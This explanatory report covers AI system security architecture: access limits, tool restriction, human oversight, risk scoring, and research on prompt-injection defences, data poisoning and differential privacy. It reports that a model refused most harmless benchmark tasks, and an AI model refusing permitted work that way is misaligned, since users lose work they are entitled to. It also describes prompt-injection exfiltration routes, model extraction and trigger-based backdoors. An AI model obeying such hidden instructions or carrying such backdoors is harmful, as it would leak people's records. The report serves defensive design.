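Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Hardening includes adversarial training, in which developers add examples of attacks to the training data. Regularisation makes a model less likely to fit individual records too closely.

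The NCSC explains the first factor in terms of a model's capacity, or how complicated a pattern it can express. A model with too little capacity performs badly, while one with too much may perform well but can memorise more of its training data, offer more room to hide malware, and behave unreliably on a wider range of unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose the insurer describes each claim with 40 facts and has 30,000 old claims. A logistic regression, which gives each fact a fixed weight and adds them up, has 41 parameters, or about one for every 730 claims. A modest neural network with two layers of 500 units has 271,501, or about nine for every claim. That is enough for the network to memorise claims, though regularisation makes this less likely.

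The NCSC recommends starting with classical, highly interpretable techniques and moving to neural networks only if the requirements justify them. If a project needs a large network, the team can try pruning it, which removes unneeded weights after training. However, the agency warns that pruning can reduce performance and that most experience with it is academic.

A model that people can understand is also easier to defend. According to the NCSC, the team can detect odd behaviour, better predict how the model will react to inputs unlike its training data, and see where it needs rules to constrain its output. ETSI's guide suggests a gradient boosting model instead of a deep neural network for fraud detection when decisions have to be transparent. Gradient boosting typically adds up the results of many small decision trees, and hundreds of trees are hard for a person to follow, so the gain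 in transparency is smaller than the example implies. The guide also recommends tools such as SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a score.

A simple model isn't safer in every respect, because it can be easier to steal. A logistic regression calculates the probability of fraud $p$ from the 40 facts like this:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{40}x_{40}$$

A broker who makes up the facts $x_1$ to $x_{40}$ and sees the exact score knows everything in the equation except the 41 parameters. Each invented claim yields one equation, so 41 well-chosen claims are enough to work out the whole model. At 40 requests a day, that takes two days. The neural network would take far longer to copy. The insurer's earlier requirement that the interface never return a number prevents this attack, since "medium" doesn't give the broker an equation to solve. The broker would have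 to collect thousands of answers instead. The simple model is therefore a reasonable choice only as long as that requirement stands, and the team should record this dependency in case somebody later asks for exact scores.

### What the model may read

A model's weights can't restrict access the way a database can, because they contain no list of who may see what. If the insurer fine-tuned a language model on its whole archive, every clerk who could ask it a question would have some access to every claim it had memorised. It is safer to use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the records stay in the database and ordinary software fetches the relevant ones for each question and adds them to the prompt. The software can check the user's rights before it fetches anything.

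ETSI requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function (5.1.2-6, shall). Its guide warns that an attacker can steer a model into unplanned actions, so the risk assessment should cover every state the model could reach and what would happen if it used its connections in the wrong order. The guide also suggests that the team list every connection with its permissions and ask a security specialist what harm the model could do with them.

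Giving an assistant the same rights as its user is too generous when the assistant also reads text from strangers. For example, a clerk may be entitled to see 300 claims. If the summariser has the clerk's rights, an instruction hidden in one claimant's letter can make it access the other 299 claims. David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's.

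Let $U$ be the set of records the user may see, and let $P_1, \dots, P_n$ be the sets that the authors of the texts in the prompt may see. The assistant may then reach only

$$U \cap P_1 \cap \dots \cap P_n$$

With one claimant's letter in the prompt, that leaves one claim out of 300.

Under this rule, an investigator can't use the assistant to check whether two claimants submitted the same invoice, because no record belongs to both claimants and the intersection is therefore empty. An ordinary program can do this instead by comparing invoice numbers across the database and returning the matches.

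The software that fetches the records has to enforce the limit. Telling the model in its instructions not to reveal other claims doesn't take away its access to them, and a hidden instruction can override that wording. The NCSC guidelines add that organisations should handle generated content according to the sensitivity of what went into it. A summary of a letter about a cancer diagnosis therefore needs the same protection as the letter.

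### What the model may do

If a model has to trigger actions, such as changing files or sending output to other systems, the guidelines call for restrictions on those actions and, where necessary, fail-safes outside the model. The simplest restriction is a narrower tool. If a function can send any text to any address, a hidden instruction could cause the model to mail the claims file to a stranger. Limiting the function to sending one of six standard letters to the address already on file means that, at worst, a claimant gets the wrong letter.

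Developers also have to manage the risks of surplus functions that come with the model, such as image reading (5.1.3-1.2). ETSI's guide proposes blocking these functions at the API or with guardrails, which are rules that limit what a model accepts or produces. It also suggests that suppliers offer a separate API for customers who only need text. Blocking images before they reach the model is more reliable than instructing the model to ignore them. Surplus functions can also harm outsiders. In one of the guide's recovery scenarios, attackers use a chatbot's surplus functions to create deepfakes, and the company finds out only when the authorities report that the misuse has lasted six months.

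Agents call for more caution. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on them with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The risks it covers include an agent gaining more privileges than intended and nobody being able to say who is accountable for its actions. According to an unofficial summary, *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), organisations should never give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On that advice, the insurer shouldn't let an agent process letters that contain diagnoses. The advice doesn't rule out a summariser that only displays text to a clerk, because that isn't an agent.

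Adding a tool can also change which controls apply. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page on its planned control overlays, defines agents by their ability to make decisions and act with limited human supervision. If the insurer let its summariser answer claimants by email without a clerk's approval, the system would probably move from the overlay for generative AI to the one for agents.

### Checks outside the model

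According to the NCSC, a team can't rely on a model to detect a sudden rise in its own error rate and has to detect it by other means. The agency describes a common design that combines several layers, some of them explicit if-then rules or decision trees outside the model. In a separate post on AI security, it gives the example of a rule-based layer that stops a model from taking damaging actions even when prompted to.

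The insurer could add a rule that every claim above €5,000 goes to an investigator, whatever the fraud model's score. A fraudster who learned to fool the model would then get at most €5,000 per claim without review. The rule doesn't depend on the model, so retraining can't weaken it. But it will send many honest claims to investigators, and fraudsters will learn to claim €4,900. To address the second problem, another rule could add up each household's claims over a year.

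Human oversight is the other outside check. ETSI recommends that systems allow it (5.1.4-1) and that people can easily assess the outputs for which they are responsible (5.1.4-2). If a team counts oversight as a risk control, ETSI requires developers or operators to design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures that reduce the risk through that oversight (5.1.4-3). An insurer that writes "a clerk reviews every summary" in its risk assessment therefore has to build technical support for that review, such as a screen that shows the letter beside the summary.

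ETSI's guide describes two ways of involving a person. With an override, the system acts and a person can cancel. According to the guide, this is sufficient for booking appointments or ordering office supplies, where mistakes have minor consequences. With manual release, the system acts only after a person approves. The guide reserves this for riskier output, such as personalised packages for customers. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), a joint paper by the French cybersecurity agency and Germany's BSI, likewise recommends human supervision for critical decisions.

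Manual release of 300 letters a day, at two minutes each, takes ten hours of work daily. Review also gets worse with routine, so ETSI's guide warns against screens that train people to click "approve" and advises organisations to test regularly whether reviewers judge correctly. The insurer could slip 20 altered summaries into a month's work. If clerks caught 12 of them, the risk assessment should assume that review stops about 60% of misleading summaries.

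### The circle between risk and design

Risk results guide the design, but a threat model needs a design to examine. The Bank of Russia lists both the risk results and the structure of the AI system as inputs to the threat model. In ETSI's guide, the risk assessment that helps a company decide whether to build a system already covers the model's architecture and number of parameters. A team therefore has to start before it has all the inputs.

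The team can start with a rough risk assessment and refine it along with the design. The NCSC recommends starting with a high-level threat model, adding detail during development, and updating it once the team has studied the specific attacks and defences. It also suggests thinking like an attacker at regular intervals and whenever the team makes a key design decision.

The first pass needs only facts that are true of every possible design. For the letter summariser, strangers write the input, the letters contain diagnoses, clerks read the output, and a misleading summary could lead to a wrong payment. These facts are enough to conclude that prompt injection matters and that weight theft probably doesn't.

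In the second pass, the team sketches two or three candidate designs and rates the threats to each. It can leave protections that every candidate needs out of the comparison. For example, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* lists design-phase measures such as segmenting the network, vetting software packages and limiting staff access, and presents them as useful whatever the system does. The insurer should adopt them, but they won't help it choose between renting a model and hosting one.

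In the third pass, the team adds controls to the better candidates and rates the threats again. It should also look for new threats, because a change that removes one risk often creates another. For example, hosting a model in-house avoids sending letters to a supplier but means loading a model file from outside. The team can stop when a pass neither changes the design nor moves a rating across the organisation's limit for acceptable risk.

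Every candidate design may still have an unacceptable risk after several passes. The team can then narrow the task, ask a senior manager to accept the risk openly, or return to the first decision and do without a model. Keeping the earlier ratings and giving a reason for each change makes it harder to quietly lower the risk estimates until the favourite design passes.

The cycle starts again after release when something relevant changes. In one example from ETSI's guide, a fraud detector gets new thresholds or new tables of risky locations, which may open new ways to evade it. In another, a company switches to a newer version of its base model because the developer has trained that version to resist evasion.

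### An illustrative example: an assistant for case files

The agency, designs and scores in this example are invented. The agency decides on housing benefit. Applicants can upload documents to their own case files, and caseworkers want an assistant that answers questions about a file and drafts summaries. The agency scores each risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5, and accepts a risk only if the score is 8 or less. Because such scores are crude, it uses them only to sort designs into acceptable and unacceptable.

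It compares three designs:

- Design A rents an outside model, which can search all cases and send email.
- Design B runs a model on the agency's own servers, fine-tuned on all past cases. It has no search function and no email tool.
- Design C runs an unmodified model on the agency's own servers. It can read only the case that the caseworker has open, and it has no email tool.

| Risk (likelihood × impact) | Design A | Design B | Design C |
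|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in a document makes the assistant disclose other cases | 4 × 5 = 20 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Memorised data reach staff who have no right to them | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| The model file carries malicious code | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Data leak at a supplier | 2 × 5 = 10 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

Hostile text is most dangerous in Design A because an applicant's document can make the assistant search other files and email the results. In Design B it can only draw out fragments that the model has memorised, and only onto a caseworker's screen. In Design C the assistant can't reach another case unless the access limit fails. If it fails, the text could bring up a whole file, which the caseworker might copy into a letter without noticing. Exposing a whole file would be worse than exposing a fragment, so the impact is 4 instead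 of 3.

Memorised data are mainly a problem for Design B, because its weights contain traces of every case but no record of who may see them. The other two models were never trained on the case files. The model file is a risk in Designs B and C because the agency loads it on its own servers, whereas in Design A the supplier loads it. A supplier leak is most serious in Design A, which sends case data to the supplier with every question. The other designs still score 5 on this risk because the scale starts at 1 and contractors maintain the agency's servers.

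No design passes at this stage. The agency then adds a control to Designs B and C by scanning the model file before loading it and running the model on an isolated machine whose only connection is a narrow channel that delivers the open case. This lowers the likelihood of harm from malicious code from 2 to 1 and the score from 10 to 5. Design B still fails because of hostile text (9) and memorised data (15), and Design A because of hostile text (20) and the supplier (10). Only Design C now passes, with scores of 8, 5, 5 and 5.

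The comparison also suggests a fourth design. If the agency rented the model as in Design A but limited it to the open case and removed the email tool, the scores would be about 8, 5, 5 and 10. Only the supplier risk would exceed the limit. Removing names and addresses before sending anything to the supplier might reduce the harm from a leak. If that lowered the impact from 5 to 4, the supplier score would fall to 8 and the design would pass. An agency without staff to run its own servers might prefer it. Both passing designs limit the assistant to one case and give it no email tool, so these two decisions matter more here than where the model runs.

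A single changed estimate can overturn the approval. If a tester found a flaw in the access limit and the agency raised the likelihood of disclosure in Design C from 2 to 3, the score would rise from 8 to 12 and none of the three designs would pass. The other three risks each have an impact of 5, so they are acceptable only at likelihood 1, since a likelihood of 2 would give a score of 10, above the limit of 8. By approving Design C, the agency is therefore judging all three to be as unlikely as its scale allows.

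The agency can be fairly confident that C is the best of the three designs, but much less confident that C is good enough. Designs A and B each fail on two risks, so changing any single estimate would not make either one pass. C would also remain the only design to pass if the agency set its limit anywhere from 8 to 14.

Testing should check the estimates on which the approval depends. The access limit is ordinary software, so testing it doesn't require a language model. A tester logs in as a caseworker, opens one case and requests a hundred others by number, through the search box and shared folders. Every request should fail. The tester also looks for ways other than email that case data could leave the system. If the caseworker's screen loads images from web addresses in the assistant's answers, hostile text could make the model write an address that contains case data, and the browser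 would send that data to the attacker's server. The screen should therefore show only plain text.

These tests may reveal a risk missing from the table. An applicant could hide a sentence in a payslip that makes the assistant describe the income as below the threshold. The attack involves only the applicant's own case, so limiting access to other cases wouldn't help. The agency might rate it 4 × 3 = 12, which is too high, and start another pass. It could have ordinary software check the income against tax records and require caseworkers to open the payslip before they approve a benefit. The hidden sentence would still distort some summaries but would rarely change a decision. The impact would fall to 2 and the score to 8, an estimate the agency would also have to test.

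## How much do architectural choices reduce risk in practice?

The benefits agency in the last example had to guess how much each design choice would lower its risks. In 2025 and 2026 researchers measured the effects of several such choices, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The strongest evidence is for limiting what a model can do, but systems with these limits complete fewer tasks. The evidence for simpler models is weaker, because most studies of them measured accuracy rather than resistance to attack.

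### Separating instructions from data

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow it:

- **Action selector.** The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so it can't react to them either.
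- **Plan, then execute.** The model chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted data. The data can't add an action but can change the content of one, such as the text of an email.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model call reads each document and returns something tightly limited, such as yes or no.
- **Two models.** One model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text. The other reads the text and has no tools.
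- **Code, then execute.** The planning model writes a complete program, which calls the tools and the reading model.
- **Context minimisation.** The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer, so the request can't shape the wording.

An insurer could use map-reduce to find which of 300 letters mention an injury, with a separate model call reading each letter. Malicious instructions in one letter could then corrupt the result for that letter but not for the other 299. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for the designs through ten case studies but don't measure how well they work.

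Most of the measurements concern CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It combines the last two-model design with the program. Suppose a clerk asks an assistant to read a letter and send the right standard reply. The planning model receives only the clerk's request and a description of the tools. It writes a program that fetches the letter, uses the reading model to choose the right kind of reply, and sends that reply. Ordinary software then runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it can check the labels against policies such as "never send private data to someone who isn't allowed to see it".

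The separation guarantees that the letter can't trigger an action that the program doesn't contain. The letter can still influence which branch of the program runs and distort the values that pass through it, so the claimant might get the wrong standard reply. Policies can stop some of these distortions, but someone has to write them. The insurer's summariser, which only shows text to a clerk, would gain almost nothing from CaMeL because it has no actions to hijack and the letter could still distort the summary.

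In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on an extended version of AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in a simulated office, bank, messaging service and travel agency. They divided the tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacked tasks per model, with hostile instructions in the data the tools returned. They switched the policies off, so the results show the effect of separation alone.

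| Model | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed, unprotected | Harmless tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test, so its last two figures cover only the other 45.

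CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an ordinary agent mainly because the planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. If a result shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add it, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in the program. Stronger models seem to anticipate more of these steps, but GPT-5.5 would still leave about 27 of every hundred such tasks unfinished with CaMeL, compared with 13 without it.

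No attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without protection, so on these figures the insurer would give up 13 tasks in 100 by using CaMeL, for no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the zero as immunity, because participants in a large public competition found attacks that worked on every leading model it covered. The reason to use separation with GPT-5.5 would be to protect against attacks that aren't in the benchmark.

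The few attacks that still got past CaMeL all exploited the boundary between two agents. In one demonstration, a database of job applicants contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent never obeyed it, but copied the text into a message to a second agent, which mistook the message for its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The system as a whole violated the guarantee even though each agent satisfied it. When Peters-Gill and colleagues passed untrusted values through a separate channel, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed fell again, to 66.0%.

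### What the rules cost

Separation alone does not prevent distorted values, and the policies against them can reduce task completion more than separation does. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 of 48 with them. With policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

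In 97 of their 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed an action that no sensible program for the task would contain, so separation was normally enough to stop it. In the other 47, stopping the attack depended on the rules. They also found flaws in CaMeL's labelling. For example, an untrusted value was marked as trusted after the program inserted it into a longer piece of text.

Garby and colleagues' own agent completed 36 of the 48 runs by letting the planning model declare, before it sees any data, which untrusted values the program may use. Two of its 1,296 attacked runs failed, both on a task where the user asks the agent to make the payment specified in a file that the attacker has replaced. Separating instructions from data cannot show whether an invoice is forged, so the insurer would still need someone to check it.

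The wording of the rules strongly affects how many tasks an agent can still complete. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a similar system, FIDES, on GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. Completed banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 52.5%, and office tasks from 75% to 59%. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a comparison on the same benchmark, in which an agent with only AgentDojo's built-in defence completed 83.7% of harmless tasks. Adding a rule set based on where data came from reduced this to 62.5%, and adding the FIDES rules reduced it to 33.2%. A team that budgets only for the architecture will underestimate the work of writing rules that its staff will accept.

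Less strict designs keep more tasks and let more attacks through. *SecureClaw* (2026) includes a comparison of three systems on AgentDojo's 629 attacked and 97 harmless tasks:

| System | Attacks that succeeded (of 629) | Harmless tasks completed (of 97) |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |
| Progent | 24 | 59 |

Progent restricts the privileges of an agent's tools, and SecureClaw lets the agent keep choosing its next step based on earlier results. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt the other two systems for it, so another team might get different figures.

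Checking each call separately also misses violations of rules that no single call breaks. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of a security team's rule that every incident ticket must be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. They check the whole program against such rules before it runs, which also avoids starting a plan that would fail at the last step.

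Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are the hardest case, because each click normally depends on what the last one produced. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, made the planner write out a response to every screen it could foresee. They report that the system keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counts as done if any of five attempts succeeds, and 28% on the first attempt. An attacker could place a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent would click through to the attacker's site, because dismissing cookie notices was already in its plan.

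These tests support the NCSC guidelines' advice to restrict a model's actions and put fail-safes outside it, as well as ETSI's rule that a system should have only the permissions it needs (5.1.2-6). None of the baselines compared here includes a warning about how many tasks a system may fail to complete under strict separation. All the tests ran in simulated environments, so the effect on losses in a working organisation remains unmeasured.

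### Filters and training

Filters inspect text before it reaches the model and block or remove suspicious passages. Training-based defences teach the model to ignore instructions in data. Both leave the agent free to choose its next step, which makes them easier to add to an existing product.

*The Devil is in the Context* offers one of the few side-by-side tests. On a set of older benchmark cases, no attack succeeded against any configuration, with or without a defence, because the underlying model was recent. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) therefore also reports results on newly generated cases:

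| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | – |
| DeBERTa (filter) | 7.5% | 40% |
| PromptArmor (filter) | 7.5% | 90% |
| SecAlign 70B (trained model) | 17.5% | – |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |

The two filters stopped the same share of attacks, but the agent could do more than twice as much work with one as with the other. An insurer therefore needs to know how much work the agent can still do, as well as the blocking rate a supplier quotes. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% may be a single attack. SecAlign's result is hard to interpret because SecAlign is a different model from the one that produced the undefended figure.

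Training models to resist prompt injection may become more effective. In *SecPO* (2026), researchers generated difficult prompt injections against a small model, then used them to train the much larger Qwen3.6-27B. The trained model resisted attacks better than one trained with SecAlign's method and was no less useful on ordinary tasks. An insurer that hosts its own model could use this method, while one that rents a model depends on its supplier's training.

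Filters and training that rely on a model's judgement have generally failed against attackers who study a defence and adapt to it, while limits enforced by separate software have held up better in the few tests so far, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

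ETSI's duty to check and sanitise inputs (5.2.1-4.1) is therefore worth following as one layer among several. The results weigh against an insurer's decision to lower its rating for prompt injection to "low" because it has bought a filter. They are also consistent with the NCSC's scepticism about such defences.

### Poisoning and model size

Until recently, researchers usually measured the strength of a poisoning attack by the percentage of training data poisoned. On that view, large models are safer because even 0.1% of their training data is more text than an attacker could practically plant.

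Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more data, as is normal practice. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models, three for each configuration.

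The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The models produced normal text when the trigger was absent.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success on Llama.

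This changes how a team should think about inspecting data. Suppose the insurer reads 500 randomly chosen records and would recognise a poisoned one on sight. If 250 of its 30,000 claims are poisoned, the chance of finding at least one is $1-(1-250/30{,}000)^{500}$, or about 98%. If the same 250 are among 3 million records, the chance is about 4%. The sample becomes nearly useless as the archive grows, while the attacker's job stays the same size. (The number 250 itself comes from language models and may be far off for a fraud classifier.)

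Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The behaviours they planted were simple, and their largest model, at 13 billion parameters, is small beside the leading models. In another experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German weakened slowly with further training on clean text.

The findings support the baselines' emphasis on checking data and recording where they came from. They weaken the case for the Bank of Russia's fallback of diluting poisoned data with verified records, because a hundredfold increase in clean data had almost no effect in the fine-tuning experiments. They also give little support to the NCSC's preference for models with no more capacity than the task needs, since the smallest models were as easy to poison as the largest. However, a smaller model needs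 less data, and a team can inspect a small dataset properly.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a trained model. In the usual method, the training software caps the influence of each example on every update of the weights and then adds random noise. If $D$ and $D'$ are two training sets that differ in one record, and $M$ is the training procedure, then for every set $S$ of possible resulting models

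$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. At $\varepsilon = 2$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4, so someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that a record was or wasn't in the training set can become at most about 88% sure, however long they study the model.

Google's VaultGemma, with one billion parameters, is a language model trained this way from the beginning. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report $\varepsilon \le 2$ and compare it with two models trained without the noise:

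| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may be due to VaultGemma's older Gemma 2 recipe rather than private training.

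The team tested the privacy benefit by giving the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorised passages, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. The test detects only copying, so it doesn't show whether someone could infer a fact about a person in other ways.

The guarantee also covers only one sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a claimant's file filled three sequences, the limit for the whole file would be $\varepsilon = 6$, and the person who started at 50% could in principle end up more than 99% sure. To protect claimants, an insurer has to define the protected record as everything about one claimant, which requires more noise.

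Adding privacy only during fine-tuning can reduce performance just as much. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), private fine-tuning at $\varepsilon = 3$ lowered Llama 3.2 1B's score for sorting news by topic from 0.901 to 0.753. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the score fell from 0.795 to 0.462, where guessing among the three answers would get about 0.33. Relaxing the limit to $\varepsilon = 8$ recovered only two points on each test, even though the formal protection is then very weak ($e^{8}$ is almost 3,000). Sinha and colleagues add that private fine-tuning does not protect personal data that the base model had already memorised.

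The NCSC guidelines list privacy techniques among the factors to weigh when choosing a model, and these results suggest weighing them carefully. For the insurer's letters, keeping the records in a database and out of the model's weights would have fewer drawbacks. None of these experiments tested a small classifier trained on tables of claims, so the insurer would have to measure the loss on its own fraud model.

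### Simpler and more interpretable models

The NCSC suggests starting with simple models that people can understand. Whether this reduces accuracy depends heavily on the data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several kinds of model on seven datasets, using a score that runs from 0 to 1. On one dataset, a logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program, scored 0.716. On another, the logistic regression scored 0.476 and XGBoost 0.942. A single decision tree scored 0.844 on that second dataset, so a team that finds its simplest model inadequate still has other models that people can read.

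*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, also describes a study of 16 classification tasks in drug research, where readable models were somewhat less accurate than opaque ones. *Transparent AI* (2025) warns that the gap may grow when the data have many variables or subtle patterns. Fraud could well be such a case, since fraudsters try to look ordinary. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those aiming for the sparsest models took much longer to train.

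Newer designs aim to combine interpretability with accuracy. The model in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) bases each prediction on a weighted average of known examples, with weights that a person can see. Its accuracy averaged 82.88% across 55 datasets, within 0.2% of its opaque counterpart. With such a model, an investigator could see which old claims had made a new one look suspicious. But the system would need those old claims to score each new one, which conflicts with ETSI's rule that non-public training data stay in the training and development environments (5.2.2-3).

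All of these studies measured accuracy or training time. None of them attacked the models or tested the NCSC's main security argument for simplicity, that people notice tampering sooner in a model they can read. The evidence does support the agency's suggestion to try a simple model first, because simple models are sometimes nearly as accurate. The insurer could test part of the security argument with a small experiment, training a logistic regression and a gradient boosting model on the same 30,000 claims, deliberately mislabelling a few hundred, and asking its investigators to find what had gone wrong in each model.

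## What has to be documented, and to which standards?

The baselines require or recommend that teams keep many records while building a machine learning system, but mostly leave the form of those records to the organisation. If a fraud model goes wrong, investigators need such records to work out which data caused the fault and which earlier version to restore, because the model file contains neither answer.

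### What the records are for

Records help a team identify which training data a poisoned source may have affected. Suppose the insurer has added 40,000 repair prices from a public website to its training data, and the site's owner announces that an intruder altered entries between 3 and 9 May. If the insurer recorded only the site's name, it has to discard or recheck all 40,000 prices. If it also recorded the time of each download, it may find that 1,200 prices, or none, were downloaded that week. The records help only after somebody reports the intrusion.

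The insurer's own archive needs similar records. If the team notes which clerk labelled each claim and later learns that one clerk was bribed, a colleague can relabel only that clerk's claims. Otherwise the team would have to relabel all 30,000.

To return to a known good state, a team needs records and the original software setup as well as a saved copy of the weights. Suppose the insurer trained version 6 of its model in April and version 7 in June. Version 6 was trained without the altered prices, but the team can only be sure of that if it recorded which data went into each version. It also needs the settings and software libraries that ran with version 6, because old weights may behave differently with new ones. The Bank of Russia recommends that firms record a version number whenever they train a model further, and check the integrity and authenticity of each version. It also recommends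 that they document changes to training and test data so that they can identify and reproduce each change.

Customers need records because they can't look inside a model that somebody else built. A supplier that has tested its fraud model only on car insurance should say so to a company that insures houses.

Records also help to prove that a team had reasons for a decision. A dated note written at the time is better evidence than an explanation written after an incident, although a team can still write a good defence of a bad decision.

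### What the European standard requires

The first record EN 304 223 requires is the assessment of business need and security risks that accompanies the decision whether to build (5.1.2-1, shall). This record exists even if the organisation decides not to build, which helps if someone later proposes the same system again.

Once the project starts, ETSI requires developers to create an audit trail covering the system's models, datasets and prompts (5.1.2-3, shall). In practice, this is a dated history of what changed and who changed it. Developers must also document the system's design and their plans for maintaining it after deployment (5.2.4-1, shall). ETSI recommends that this documentation include the sources of training data, the intended scope and limitations, guardrails, retention times, how often to review the system and how it might fail (5.2.4-1.1, should).

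For public training data, developers must document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it (5.2.4-2, shall). Recording the address of each source and the date and time of collection is only a recommendation (5.2.4-2.1, should). A developer who wrote only "public websites, 2025" could plausibly claim conformity but couldn't trace whether its data included the altered repair prices.

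The provision also covers only public data, so the insurer's claims archive falls under the audit trail and the recommendation to list data sources. Neither mentions who labelled a claim.

ETSI recommends logging changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model, and to other settings that affect how the system works (5.2.4-3, should). Suppose an engineer shortens the summariser's prompt to save money and deletes the sentence telling the model to copy amounts exactly. When wrong amounts appear in the summaries, the team could find that edit in the log. Without a log, they might spend days looking for an attack. Since the mandatory audit trail must include prompts, an auditor might treat a missing log as a breach despite the word "should".

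Developers must release hashes for the components they hand over (5.2.4-1.2, shall), so that a customer can match the documentation to a particular file. The standard only recommends that they make the design documentation available to operators and data custodians (5.2.4-1, should). As a customer, the insurer can rely on the standard for the information its users need and for warnings about unresolved threats, but it would have to ask for the rest in its contract.

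A customer that uses a poorly documented component must justify that choice in writing (5.2.3-2, shall). This gives customers who can choose between suppliers a reason to prefer those that document their models well.

### American, Russian and EU rules

The Secure Software Development Framework divides documentation among several tasks, none of which prescribes a form. PO.1.2 covers documenting the security requirements that software has to meet, PW.1.2 covers tracking requirements, risks and design decisions, and PS.3.2 covers collecting and sharing provenance data for each release. Booth and colleagues extend provenance to the libraries, frameworks and pipelines used in training. PW.1.2 is the most useful task for architecture because it links each design decision to the risk that prompted it.

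The records for a US authorisation to operate are more formal. Under NIST's Risk Management Framework, the authorising official receives a package with three main parts. The security plan lists the controls and how the system implements them, the assessment report gives the assessors' findings, and the plan of action and milestones lists unresolved weaknesses with a schedule for fixing them.

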